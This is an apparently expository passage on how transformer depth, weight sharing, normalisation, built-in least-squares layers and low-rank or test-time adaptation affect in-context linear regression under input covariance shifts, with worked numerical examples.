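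To be copied reliably, an exactly matching example must outweigh all the others combined. If its score exceeds each of the others by $g$, its weight among $M$ examples is $1/(1 + (M-1)e^{-g})$. To reach 99%, $g$ must be about 8.3 with 40 examples and 18.4 with a million. The required $g$ grows as $\ln M$, which agrees with the abrupt switch from uniform averaging to single tokens that *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) derives for equally distant tokens. With the same parameters, a model that copies reliably from a short prompt will therefore go back to averaging on a sufficiently long one.

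Attention weights are easy to sharpen, but the prompt may contain no example close to the query. If the layer copies the label of an example at distance $r$ from the query, its squared error, averaged over standard Gaussian task vectors, is $r^2$. With standard Gaussian inputs and a typical query, reaching a normalised error of 0.1 takes about 27 examples in two dimensions and about 80 billion in twenty. OLS makes no error with two and twenty examples, respectively. Copying needs fewer examples when a few directions carry most of the input variance, because close neighbours are then more common. Its accuracy on finite prompts therefore depends on the covariance.

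Training on ordinary regression prompts does not seem to lead to copying. In He and colleagues' experiments, the attention weights grew at first and then shrank. In their approximate theory, the loss of a layer with two or more heads approaches its minimum as the weights in $U$ approach zero. With 40 examples and no exact match, averaging over all of them gives a lower loss than copying, and the averaging solution depends on the training covariance.

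## How do depth and weight sharing change robustness?

The full transformers that tolerated some covariate shifts had 12 layers, and softmax attention alone does not explain their success. Extra layers can also make a linear attention model more robust, but only if the input covariance varied between its training prompts. A deep model trained on a single covariance can do far worse after a shift than a one-layer model. Sharing weights between layers reduces this fragility.

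### Several layers, several gradient steps

A single layer takes one gradient step from $w = 0$. In a stack, each layer also updates the label entries of the examples:

$$y_i \leftarrow y_i - \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N y_j\, x_j^\top A\, x_i .$$

After the first layer, each label entry holds a residual, the true label minus the label predicted from the current estimate of $w$. The second layer applies the same rule to the residuals, which amounts to a second gradient step from where the first ended. von Oswald and colleagues describe this as gradient descent that changes the data instead of the regression weights. The query's label entry starts at zero and accumulates the negative of the prediction, so the model flips that entry's sign at the end. The sums have to leave out the query's own column because its label entry is no longer zero after the first layer.

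The small prompt from the beginning has inputs $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, labels 2 and 3, and the query $(1, 1)$. With $A = 0.5\,I$, the first layer moves the estimate of $w$ to $(1, 0.75)$ and the prediction to 1.75. The residuals are now 0 and 2.25, so the second layer changes only the second coefficient, to 1.31, and the prediction rises to 2.31. After ten layers the prediction is 3.83, close to the right answer of 4.

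If every layer has the same $A$, the error in the estimate of $w$ after $L$ layers is

$$(I - A\hat\Lambda)^L\, w .$$

If the layers have different matrices, the power becomes a product of one factor per layer. To check that a trained layer behaves like a reusable step, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer, multiplied its updates by 0.75 to keep them stable, and applied it repeatedly. The loss kept falling, as it did for repeated steps of explicit gradient descent.

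### Deep models trained on one covariance

If all the training prompts are long and share the covariance Λ, one layer with $A = \Lambda^{-1}$ has zero error. It leaves no residuals for later layers to fit, so depth adds nothing, which Bordelon and colleagues prove for any depth. Extra layers can also slow training. With a single layer, the error along a direction with input variance λ falls exponentially in $\lambda^3 t$, where $t$ is the training time. In the limit of infinite depth, it falls only in proportion to $1/(\lambda^3 t)$.

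Depth helps on short prompts, where the prompt's own covariance differs from Λ. In high dimensions, with Λ = I and twice as many examples as dimensions, Bordelon and colleagues' theory gives a normalised error of 0.33 for one layer and 0.19 for two layers with shared weights. The error approaches zero as the number of layers grows.

After a covariate shift, though, the deep model is as badly tuned as the shallow one, and it repeats its mistake in every layer. For a model trained on long prompts, Bordelon and colleagues derive the error on a new covariance Λ′, which for standard Gaussian task vectors is

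$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left[\big((I-\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda')^L\big)^\top \Lambda'\, (I-\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda')^L\right].$$

With $L$ layers, the normalised error is the same weighted average as for one layer, but with $(r-1)^{2L}$ in place of $(r-1)^2$, where $r$ is the ratio of test to training variance in a direction. Each layer reduces the error in directions where $r$ is below 2 but overshoots where $r$ is above 2, so the error in those directions grows exponentially with depth.

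| Test inputs | $L = 1$ | $L = 2$ | $L = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% larger than in training | 0.044 | 0.002 | 0.000004 |
| Twice as large | 9 | 81 | 6,561 |
| Variances 4 and 1 swapped | 7.3 | 65 | 5,249 |

When a covariance with eigenvalues 4 and 1 is rotated by less than about 28 degrees, both values of $r$ are under 2, and adding layers eventually removes the error. At larger angles, adding layers makes the error worse.

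### Deep models trained on rotated covariances

Bordelon and colleagues then rotate the covariance at random in each training prompt, keeping its eigenvalues fixed. No direction is special any more, so $A$ can't encode anything useful about individual directions. Under gradient flow from zero, $A$ stays a multiple of the identity, and the model learns plain gradient descent with a single step size.

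For the earlier covariances $\operatorname{diag}(4, 1)$ and $\operatorname{diag}(1, 4)$, a step of size 0.4 multiplies the error in the direction with variance 4 by $1 - 0.4\cdot 4 = -0.6$, and the error in the direction with variance 1 by $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. Both squares are 0.36, so the normalised error after $L$ layers is $0.36^L$ for either covariance and for any rotation of them. The error is 0.13 with two layers and 0.00004 with ten. A model trained only on $\operatorname{diag}(4, 1)$ would have no error on that covariance, but with two layers its error on $\operatorname{diag}(1, 4)$ would be 65.

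(Training would choose a smaller step in a shallow model, because the high-variance direction contributes more to the loss. The best shared step rises from 0.26 for one layer to 0.32 for two, where the error is 0.048, and approaches 0.4 as layers are added.)

With more than two eigenvalues, progress is slower. The step size has to stay below about $2/\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue, or the errors in that direction would diverge. A direction with a hundredth of that variance then needs on the order of a hundred steps. Bordelon and colleagues work out the consequences when the eigenvalues fall off as $\lambda_k \propto k^{-\nu}$ and the label variance beyond the first $k$ directions falls off as $k^{-\nu\beta}$. On infinitely long prompts, the error of a fully trained model then declines with depth as

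$$L^{-\beta} .$$

For standard Gaussian task vectors and eigenvalues $1/k^2$, β is 1/2, so halving the error takes four times as many layers. In a finite number of dimensions, the error falls exponentially once $L$ exceeds the condition number.

In the theory of Bordelon and colleagues, depth, width, prompt length and training time each add a separate term to the error, so unlimited examples cannot make up for too few layers, or the reverse. They also trained softmax models with different weights in each layer, with and without MLPs, and more depth still lowered the error.

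Training on rotations makes this model handle every rotation equally well, but it remains sensitive to scale because its step size depends on how large the training inputs were. A step of 0.4 is stable only for variances below 5. If the largest training variance was 4, inputs 12% larger already reach this limit. With inputs twice as large, the normalised error is 23 with one layer and 680 with two.

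### How many layers does a range of covariances need?

Gatmiry and colleagues ask how deep a linear attention model must be to predict well for every covariance whose eigenvalues lie in a given interval. Here κ is the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end. The interval covers the eigenvalues from all prompts, so κ is 4 for the covariances $I$ and $4I$ together, although each has a condition number of 1.

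They first consider layers that update the labels but leave the inputs as they are. Suppose layer $t$ takes a step of size $a_t$. In a direction with variance λ, the stack multiplies the error by

$$p(\lambda) = (1-a_1\lambda)(1-a_2\lambda)\cdots(1-a_L\lambda) .$$

This is a polynomial of degree $L$ that equals 1 at λ = 0 and must be close to zero over the whole interval. A low-degree polynomial can't drop that quickly and then stay small. Gatmiry and colleagues show that with fewer than a constant multiple of $\sqrt\kappa$ layers, the prediction on some prompt is off by at least a fixed fraction of the right answer. Their proof allows an arbitrary matrix in each layer. It extends the scaling argument that rules out a single layer, using the fact that $L$ such layers produce a polynomial of degree at most $2L$ in the scale of the inputs.

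Suitably rescaled Chebyshev polynomials stay smallest over an interval, and their roots give the best step sizes, one for each layer. For variances between 1 and 4 and two layers, the steps are 0.28 and 0.69. The first step mainly fits high-variance directions and the second low-variance ones. The worst normalised error for any variance in the interval is 0.048, compared with 0.13 for two equal steps of 0.4. In general, Chebyshev steps need on the order of $\sqrt\kappa$ layers, which matches the lower bound, while equal steps need on the order of $\kappa$.

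The bound is much lower if layers may also transform the inputs. The output of an unrestricted layer contains products of three entries of its input matrix, so each layer can triple the degree of the polynomial. $L$ layers can therefore reach degree $3^L$, which reduces the required number of layers to order $\log\kappa$. These bounds do not cover the softmax layer of Peng and colleagues, which copies the label of a matching example.

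### Layers that transform the inputs

Newton's method for matrix inversion achieves the logarithmic rate. Let $S = X^\top X$, and let $M$ be a rough guess at its inverse. The update is

$$M \leftarrow 2M - MSM .$$

To invert the single number 4 from an initial guess of 0.1, the updates give 0.16, 0.218 and 0.246, approaching 0.25. The relative errors, including that of the initial guess, are 0.6, 0.36, 0.13 and 0.017, each the square of the one before. This repeated squaring makes the method much faster than gradient descent. After $k$ updates, $M$ contains powers of $S$ up to order $2^{k+1}-1$, whereas $k$ gradient steps only reach order $k$.

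*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* gives weights that let a transformer run $k$ of these updates in $k + 8$ layers. Each token carries its input $x_i$ and the transformed input $M x_i$. Attention between the tokens produces $MSM x_i$, and an MLP completes the update. Three of the eight extra layers set up the starting guess, and the other five turn the final $M$ into a prediction. The construction uses ReLU attention and needs a token width proportional to $d$.

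The table gives the number of layers each method needs to reduce the error in every coefficient to 1%, using the best step sizes or starting guess for the interval. The Newton column includes the eight additional layers.

| κ | Equal gradient steps | Chebyshev steps | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| 100 | 231 | 27 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 23,026 | 265 | 36 |

Trained linear attention models do learn to transform their inputs, in a simpler way. von Oswald and colleagues trained multi-layer models on ten-dimensional problems and found that they outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant of gradient descent that they call GD++ accounts for the difference. Besides taking a gradient step, each layer replaces every input with

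$$x \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x ,$$

where $X$ here has the inputs as its columns and γ is a learned number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, and so makes the variances more equal. The labels are still a linear function of the new inputs, with different coefficients, so the regression problem keeps the same right answer as long as the query goes through the same transformation.

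A single transformation $x \leftarrow (I - g\hat\Lambda)x$ can equalize the input variances. Suppose the inputs in a long prompt have variances 4 and 1. With $g = 1/7$, these become $4\cdot(3/7)^2$ and $1\cdot(6/7)^2$, which are both 0.735. One gradient step of size $1/0.735$ then gives the exact answer. This works equally well if the axes are swapped or rotated, because the layer computes the transformation from the prompt's own covariance.

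But $g$ and the step size are still fixed. With the same two values, a direction with variance 2.5 gets a coefficient 41% too large. If the inputs double, the variance of 4 becomes 16, and the coefficient in that direction is 36 times too large. A single plain step of 0.4 would have made it 6.4 times too large. Transforming the inputs makes each layer more powerful but also makes the polynomial grow faster outside the range for which training tuned it.

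von Oswald and colleagues matched GD++ to two kinds of trained model. In one, a layer with shared weights ran twice. In the other, five layers each had their own weights, and the researchers had to fit a separate step size and a separate γ to each layer. Both models also tracked GD++ on inputs drawn from wider or narrower ranges than in training. As with the single layer, this is evidence about which algorithm the model runs, and not evidence that the algorithm is robust.

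GPT-2 models seem to gain more from depth than gradient steps would allow. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* also reports a 20-dimensional experiment in which the input covariance had ten eigenvalues of 100 and ten of 1, with new random axes in every prompt. A trained 12-layer model came close to the result of 21 Newton updates, as with identity covariance, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. In the identity-covariance experiments, each middle layer advanced by roughly three Newton updates, so the trained network was not just using the construction above, which performs one per layer. The paper therefore concludes only that the transformer runs some second-order method.

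A covariance with only two eigenvalues is an easy test, because two well-chosen step sizes would be enough on very long prompts. On prompts of at most 40 examples, the eigenvalues of $\hat\Lambda$ spread out, which makes the problem harder. The paper's comparison with conjugate gradient is more convincing, because that method finds the best combination of the available gradient steps for each prompt and still converged more slowly than the transformer. But these test prompts also came from the training distribution.

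### Layers that each fit one covariance

Giving each layer its own step size makes a model more accurate, but the extra freedom can be harmful. Suppose half the training prompts have covariance $\operatorname{diag}(4, 1)$ and half have $\operatorname{diag}(1, 4)$, and the model has two layers with step sizes 1/4 and 1. The first layer removes all the error in directions with variance 4, and the second removes all the error in directions with variance 1, so the training loss is zero.

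On the test covariance $2.5\,I$, halfway between the two variances, the first layer multiplies the error by 0.375 and the second by −1.5, giving a normalised error of 0.32. Two layers with a shared step of 0.32 would have an error of 0.048 on the training prompts but only 0.002 on this covariance.

More layers can make the failure on new input covariances much worse. With nine layers of step size 1 and one of step size 1/4, the training loss is still zero, so no training prompt would reveal the problem. Yet the error at input covariance $2.5\,I$ is about 208.

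Gatmiry and colleagues prove that an $L$-layer model can minimise the training loss and still fail on a new covariance. Their training distribution has $L$ covariances. One is at the upper end of the allowed interval, and the others have all their eigenvalues within a factor of two of the lower end. Each layer inverts one of the covariances, so the model has zero loss and is a global minimiser. On a covariance in the middle of the interval, every layer but one overshoots by at least a factor of three, and the squared error grows at least as fast as $9^{L-1}$.

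For an interval from 1 to 16 and the test covariance $8I$, for instance, the normalised error is at least $0.25\cdot 9^{L-1}$, which is about 97 million with ten layers. If one test prompt in 97 million had this covariance and the rest came from the training distribution, the average error would be as high as that of always predicting zero. An exponentially small shift can therefore break the model, in the sense that very few prompts change, although those few change a lot.

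### What shared weights guarantee

A looped transformer applies one layer several times with the same weights. Dehghani and colleagues introduced a version in 2018 as *Universal Transformers*. In linear regression, a looped model with fixed inputs repeats the same preconditioned gradient step, so it cannot assign each layer to a different covariance.

Looping reduces expressive power only slightly if the layers can transform the inputs. Gatmiry and colleagues point out that the construction for Newton's method uses the same weights in each update, so a looped model with eight additional layers also needs only about $\log\kappa$ loops. The loss is larger when the inputs are fixed, because the looped models they analyse need on the order of $\kappa$ loops, while a model with a separate Chebyshev step in each layer needs only on the order of $\sqrt\kappa$ layers.

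Training limits how large the shared step can be. If the step overshoots on even a small share of the training prompts, repeating it $L$ times makes the loss enormous. The step at the global minimum must therefore be stable for all variances up to nearly the largest in training. With separate weights, one layer can overshoot as long as another cancels the error on the training prompts.

Gatmiry and colleagues' guarantee makes this precise for linear attention with fixed inputs. Let the training eigenvalues lie between $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$. For every direction, at least a share ε of the training prompts must have a variance of at least $(1-\delta)\lambda_{\max}$ along it. Take the matrix $A$ with the lowest training loss among those whose eigenvalues lie between $1/\lambda_{\max}$ and $1/\lambda_{\min}$. The guarantee then covers any test distribution whose eigenvalues lie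 between $\lambda_{\min}$ and $(1-\delta')\lambda_{\max}$, where

$$\delta' = \delta + \frac{\ln(d/\varepsilon')}{L}$$

and $\varepsilon'$, which must not exceed ε, is the desired error on a scale where predicting zero scores $d$. The proof bounds the test error by the larger of $\varepsilon'$ and $d(1-1/\kappa)^L$. (The theorem itself is stated with the smaller of two similar terms, which the proof does not support.)

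Both conditions can require many loops. With $d = 10$ and a target of 1% of the error of predicting zero, the logarithm is 4.6, so bringing δ′ within 0.1 of δ takes at least 46 loops. The second term takes 35 loops to reach the same target for κ = 8 and 459 for κ = 100. The guarantee also ends just below the largest training variance, so it does not cover inputs on a much larger scale than in training.

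Weight sharing also makes the effect of additional layers more predictable. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that if, for every possible covariance, the loss only rises or only falls as layers are added, all the layers must have the same matrix. Layers with different steps can have opposite effects on the error. In a direction with variance 3, a layer with step 1/4 reduces the error to a quarter, while a layer with step 1 doubles it. For each covariance, a looped model's loss eventually only rises or only falls with more loops. If the shared step is too large for a test covariance, the loss rises with every additional loop past some point.

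Residuals on the examples can be used to distinguish these cases without the query's label. Gatmiry and colleagues show that when labels are exact, small residuals imply a small error on the query, in proportion to the query's length as measured by the inverse of the prompt's covariance. A model could therefore stop once its residuals are small enough. Residuals that grow from loop to loop mean that the step is too large for the prompt, so they could also serve as a warning.

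### Experiments with looped models

Gatmiry and colleagues tested linear attention models with fixed inputs, using $d = 10$ and 20 examples per prompt. Every covariance was a multiple of the identity, $sI$. In the first experiment, they drew $s$ uniformly between 1 and κ for both training and testing, with κ set to 2, 4 or 8. Wider ranges required more layers, as the theory predicts. Looped models needed nearly the same number of loops as the other models needed layers, so sharing weights had little effect on the depth required for these modest values of κ.

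In the second experiment, they trained on only 2, 5 or 9 values of $s$, evenly spaced between 1 and 8. At test time, they drew $s$ from a window around each training value and gradually widened the window, up to 0.5 on either side. The looped models were more robust in all three settings. The difference was largest with two training values. With more training values, widening the window barely affected the looped model.

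These results support the theory but test it narrowly. The test windows stay near the training values, while the theorem's worst cases are far from them. With only two training values, 1 and 8, no test prompt has an $s$ between 1.5 and 7.5. The covariances are also multiples of the identity, which have no preferred directions, so the experiments do not show how looped models trained on a limited set of covariances perform when the axes are swapped or rotated.

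Results for full transformers are more mixed. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared Garg and colleagues' 12-layer GPT-2 model with a single GPT-2 layer run 20 times, which has about a twelfth as many parameters. After training on Garg and colleagues' regression problems, the two models were about equally accurate on prompts like those in training.

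The looped model needed the original prompt added to the layer's input at every loop. Without this, its error grew quickly when it ran for more loops than in training. The number of loops used in training also mattered. With 12, which gave the looped model the same effective depth as the standard model, it was less accurate, and a model trained with too few loops could diverge when it ran for longer. A model trained with enough loops settled on a prediction that further loops hardly changed.

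The looped model did better than the standard one when the input covariance was skewed, but worse when all the inputs were three times as large as in training. Yang and colleagues attribute both results to a bias toward simpler solutions, and conclude that the looped model did not learn an algorithm that works for every input distribution.

The linear theory would predict the failure on larger inputs. Training used a single covariance, and tripling the inputs multiplies every variance by nine, far outside the range in which a shared step would be stable. The success on skewed inputs is harder to explain with this theory. If Yang and colleagues scaled those inputs as Garg and colleagues did, the variance in the strongest direction is 12.5, which should also have made plain gradient steps diverge. Other parts of the network may limit the divergence, as in Garg and colleagues' model, and the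 experiment does not separate their effects from that of looping.

### Does training find the fragile solutions?

Gatmiry and colleagues prove that fragile minimisers exist, but not that training leads to them. Bordelon and colleagues' results suggest that training might not. With randomly rotated covariances, long prompts and exact labels, the loss depends on one step size per layer, and swapping the step sizes of two layers doesn't change it. If all the step sizes start at zero, they therefore receive the same gradient and stay equal throughout training, so the model behaves exactly like a looped one even though each layer has its own weights. Bordelon and colleagues' simulations confirmed this.

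This result depends on the exactly equal start. Suppose two layers share the step $a$, and we change their steps to $a + e$ and $a - e$. In a direction with variance λ, their combined effect on the error changes from $(1-a\lambda)^2$ to

$$(1-a\lambda)^2 - e^2\lambda^2 .$$

For small $e$, this is closer to zero than the original value, unless that value was zero. Separating the steps slightly therefore lowers the loss on every covariance. The solution with equal steps is a stationary point but not a minimum, unless its error is zero. Random starting weights or noisy gradients would create small differences between the layers, and further training would tend to enlarge them. von Oswald and colleagues' five-layer model fits this account, since matching its predictions required a different step size in each layer.

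Unequal steps can still be robust. Chebyshev steps are unequal, but their worst error for variances between 1 and 4 is lower than that of equal steps, so they are the right choice when prompts may have any variance in that interval. The steps 1/4 and 1 are harmful because the training data contained only the two end points. If the training covariances covered the interval densely, a model with those steps would have a high training loss, and training would favour steps closer to Chebyshev's. Beyond the interval, Chebyshev steps diverge slightly faster than equal ones. With two layers and inputs twice as large as in training, they multiply the error in the strongest direction by 35, compared with 29 for two equal steps of 0.4.

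## Can the model correct for the new covariance in other ways?

A deep linear model uses step sizes fixed in training, so it diverges on inputs far outside the training range. One remedy is to let the layer divide by a quantity computed from the prompt, which linear attention cannot do. Another is to keep the linear layer and change its weights after training.

### Division by normalisation

With a single input variable, least squares needs only one division. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the means of a prompt's inputs and labels, $V$ the variance of the inputs, and $C$ the covariance between inputs and labels. The prediction is

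$$\hat y = \bar y + \frac{C}{V}\,(x_{\text{query}} - \bar x).$$

Linear attention can compute $C$ and $V$, which are averages of products, but not their ratio. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, Hagiwara (2026) obtains the ratio from layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries from each entry and divides the results by the entries' standard deviation. This use of layer normalisation goes back to Akyürek and colleagues.

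The construction has two layers and four entries per token. The first layer subtracts the means from the inputs and labels. The second computes $V$ and the numerator $p = C(x_{\text{query}} - \bar x)$, and writes them into the query's token as

$$(V,\; \epsilon p,\; -\epsilon p,\; -V),$$

where ε is a very small constant. These entries have mean zero and a standard deviation of almost exactly $V/\sqrt2$, so the normalisation divides $\epsilon p$ by $V$. The output weights then undo the factor ε.

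With $V = 4$, $p = 12$ and ε = 0.001, the result is correctly 3.00. Doubling all the inputs gives $V = 16$ and $p = 96$, and the result is 6.00, which is also correct because the true value doubles too. A layer that always divided by 4 would give 24. The constant ε has to be small because the numerator also contributes to the standard deviation. With ε = 1, the first result would be 0.95.

Hagiwara trained ten such networks to output the least-squares estimate. In two of them, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in the second normalisation correlated above 0.9 with $1/V$. In the most accurate network the correlation was only 0.51, so that network probably relied on a different method. The inputs all came from a standard Gaussian, with 50 examples per prompt, so $V$ typically differed from 1 by only about 20%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the learned division would still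 work at $V = 4$.

### Why one divisor is not enough

With several input variables, dividing by a single number cannot undo a swap or rotation of the axes, as the earlier examples showed. For the layer trained on variances 4 and 1, the table compares a single divisor with finer kinds of division. The errors are normalised and are for long prompts and standard Gaussian task vectors.

| What the layer divides by | Inputs twice as large | Axes swapped | Axes rotated by 45° |
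|---|---|---|---|
| Training covariance only | 9 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| Training covariance, rescaled to the prompt's total variance | 0 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| Each coordinate's variance in the prompt | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| The prompt's full covariance matrix | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping or rotating the axes leaves the total variance at 5, so rescaling by the total variance cannot correct for either change. Dividing each coordinate by its own factor corrects for the swap. After a 45-degree rotation, however, both coordinates have variance 2.5 and a correlation of 0.6, and dividing each coordinate separately cannot remove that correlation. A general correction has to invert the whole covariance matrix.

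### Least squares inside the layer

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, build this inverse into an attention layer, which they call the mesa-layer. ("Mesa-optimisation" means optimisation that a trained model carries out internally.) If the keys are the inputs and the values are the labels, the layer predicts

$$\hat y = \Big(\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} \Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} x_{\text{query}} ,$$

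which is ridge regression with a learned penalty λ. When λ is very large, the inverse is close to a multiple of the identity and the layer reduces to linear attention.

The layer updates the inverse, $R$, one example at a time. It starts from $R = I/\lambda$, and each new input $x$ changes it to

$$R - \frac{R x x^\top R}{1 + x^\top R x} .$$

The denominator is a single number, so building up the full matrix inverse takes only one scalar division per example. On the small prompt with inputs $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and λ = 0.01, the diagonal entries of $R$ fall from 100 to 0.249 and 0.990. The prediction is 3.97, close to the correct answer, 4. Doubling the first input coordinate leaves the prediction at 3.97, whereas the fixed-matrix layer's prediction went from 4 to 7.

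The penalty leaves the layer mildly sensitive to input scale. Along an eigenvector of $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ with eigenvalue $h$, the layer recovers the fraction $h/(h+\lambda)$ of the coefficient, which gets closer to 1 as the inputs get larger. Because this fraction is between 0 and 1, the layer never does worse than predicting zero when labels are exact.

Training may not make good use of a built-in solver. Suppose there is one input variable, the penalty λ equals the typical value of $\sum_i x_i^2$ in training, and the layer has learned to double the query to compensate for the shrinkage. At $r$ times the training variance, the layer recovers $2r/(r+1)$ times the true coefficient. This factor is 1 at $r = 1$, which is correct, but 1.6 at $r = 4$, so the weights still encode the training variance. Short prompts with exact labels would discourage this solution, because only a small λ gives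 accurate predictions on all of them.

The recursion adds two vector-matrix products and two vector-vector products per example. More seriously, it must process the examples in order, which makes training slow on modern hardware.

von Oswald and colleagues tested the layer on sequences in which a hidden matrix, new for each sequence, turns each state into the next. A single mesa-layer had a much lower error than one linear attention layer, and a slightly lower error than six. A softmax layer followed by a mesa-layer also outperformed a seven-layer transformer. The training and test sequences came from the same distribution, so the results show the value of a built-in solver but not its robustness to new covariances.

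### A faster solver for language models

von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, remove the need to process examples in order. Their layer keeps two running sums, $G$ for the label information and $H$ for the input covariance.

When token $t$ arrives, with key vector $k_t$ and value vector $v_t$, the layer multiplies both sums by $\gamma_t$, then adds $\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$ to $G$ and $\beta_t k_t k_t^\top$ to $H$. The numbers $\gamma_t$ and $\beta_t$, both between 0 and 1, control how quickly the layer discounts old tokens and how much weight it gives the new one. The layer's output for a query vector $q_t$ is $G (H + D)^{-1} q_t$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of penalties.

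The layer applies the inverse with the conjugate gradient method, which, unlike a stack of linear attention layers, computes its step sizes from the matrix it is given. Conjugate gradient needs at most about as many steps as gradient descent with Chebyshev step sizes, but does not require knowing the range of variances in advance. In exact arithmetic, it never needs more steps than there are dimensions.

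With $k$ solver steps, the layer needs roughly $k$ times as much arithmetic as linear attention, and with zero steps it is linear attention with gates. The second running sum adds less than 1% to the model's total memory use. von Oswald and colleagues trained with 30 steps everywhere, but a rule that stopped each solve once it was accurate enough used only about nine on average, with no loss of performance. Condition numbers varied widely inside the trained models. In each layer, they grew with the length of the text in one or two heads, and these heads needed the most steps. The same rule would give more steps to a prompt whose inputs had become badly conditioned after a covariate shift.

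The main experiments used language models with up to a billion parameters. The largest MesaNet predicted text about as well as a transformer of the same size, but scored lower on retrieving facts from its context (41.8% against 52.3%). Neither result isolates the effect of a new input covariance.

### More precise gradient steps

Liu and colleagues treat least squares as a numerical problem and ask whether a network can learn gradient descent itself to high precision. They first trained a 12-layer transformer on five-dimensional problems with 20 examples each. When they made the task vectors ten times as large, the transformer's squared error rose by a factor of $10^8$. Squared labels grow by a factor of 100 in this test, so the normalised error rose by a factor of about a million. This result is about task shift, because the test rescaled only the task vector and the labels and kept the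 singular values of the input matrix fixed, although the paper describes it as scaling the inputs.

Part of the problem is that softmax transformers multiply imprecisely. Even an eight-layer transformer trained only to multiply pairs of numbers had a squared error of about $10^{-6}$. Liu and colleagues therefore turned to gated convolutions, which multiply each token's entries by weighted sums over the other tokens and can represent products exactly.

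Models that replaced attention with gated convolutions did as badly as the transformer when trained directly on regression. A three-layer version did much better when it was trained to output the gradient at a given estimate of $w$ and then applied repeatedly in an outer loop. Its squared error was about $10^{-12}$, 100,000 times lower than that of the best transformer, and its error increased 10,000 times less on larger task vectors. Linear attention trained in the same way was about as precise on familiar problems, but it generalised almost as poorly as the transformer and its estimates eventually diverged. A model that can represent the gradient exactly therefore does not necessarily learn it in a general form.

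Adding layer normalisation made the errors more than 1,000 times larger. Normalisation can let the network divide, as in Hagiwara's construction, but it may make other parts of the network less precise.

An exact gradient would remain correct for any input covariance, but the outer loop also needs a suitable step size. In these experiments, the squared singular values of the input matrix ranged from 1 to 25, so the best fixed step size was 1/13. If the inputs doubled, the largest squared singular value would be 100, and each step would multiply the error in that direction by about −6.7. To keep working under a covariate shift, the loop would have to compute its step size from each prompt, as conjugate gradient does.

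### Adding a low-rank correction

The alternative is to keep linear attention and update its weights. For long prompts, adapting from Λ to Λ′ means replacing $A = \Lambda^{-1}$ with $\Lambda'^{-1}$, so the required change is

$$\Lambda'^{-1} - \Lambda^{-1} = \Lambda'^{-1}(\Lambda - \Lambda')\Lambda^{-1} .$$

The outer factors on the right are invertible, so this matrix has the same rank as $\Lambda - \Lambda'$. That rank matters for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models by training few parameters. LoRA freezes the trained weights and adds the product of one matrix and the transpose of another, each with $r$ columns, so the change has rank at most $r$. For $d = 20$ and $r = 2$, the two matrices have 80 entries in total, compared with 400 in $A$.

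A low-rank adapter can correct some severe shifts. Moving the input mean from zero to $m$ adds $mm^\top$ to the second-moment matrix, so a rank-one adapter, $-mm^\top/(1 + \lVert m\rVert^2)$, removes the error. In ten dimensions with a mean of 2 in every coordinate, this lowers the normalised error from 1,312 to zero. Swapping the variances of two axes requires a rank-two adapter. Scaling all the inputs by the same constant requires a full-rank adapter, even though multiplying the layer's output by one number would correct the shift equally well.

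An adapter of lower rank than the full correction can still remove most of the error. For a layer trained on identity covariance in 20 dimensions and tested on Garg and colleagues' skewed inputs, the exact correction has rank 20, but nearly all the error comes from the directions in which the inputs vary most. The best rank-one adapter lowers the normalised error from 84 to 0.79, and the best rank-two adapter to 0.08.

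If the new covariance is known, the adapter follows from the formula, and unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate that covariance. Otherwise, the adapter has to be learned from labelled prompts with the new covariance. Either way, the layer ends up with another fixed matrix, so after adapting to swapped axes it would have a normalised error of 7.3 on the original inputs.

*Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation* (Li, Rawat and Oymak, 2024) studies LoRA for a change in the task covariance. It bounds the adapted layer's error when the labels have no noise, the old and new covariances have the same eigenvectors, and the total variance of the labels stays the same. An adapter of rank $r$ can then refit the layer to the new tasks along $r$ of these eigenvectors.

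(As printed, the bound gives the remaining eigenvectors their error on the old tasks, which can be too low. Suppose there are two directions with identity input covariance, ten examples per prompt, and task variances that change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1. The bound for a rank-one adapter is 0.168, but even the best full-rank layer has an error of 0.209. Using the old weights' error on the new tasks instead gives the correct value for rank one, 0.213.)

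The bound measures the shift by the eigenvalues of $\Lambda^{1/2}\Psi\Lambda^{1/2}$, where $\Psi$ is the task covariance. These eigenvalues do not always reflect a change in input covariance. If $\Psi$ is always $\Lambda^{-1}$, for instance, the matrix is the identity for every $\Lambda$, yet $A$ still has to change. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the input covariance was always the identity, and only the task variances changed. Such a shift is easier to correct, because with long training prompts $A$ is close to $\Lambda^{-1}$ whatever the task covariance.

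### Training on the prompt's own examples

Test-time training updates the weights separately for each new task. Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, analyse a single gradient step on a linear attention layer. They set aside $k$ of the labelled examples and have the layer predict their labels from the other $n$. Let $u$ be the average of $y_i x_i$ over those $n$ examples. The step changes the learned matrix to

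$$A + 2\eta \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(y_j - x_j^\top A u\big)\, x_j\, u^\top ,$$

which is a change of rank one.

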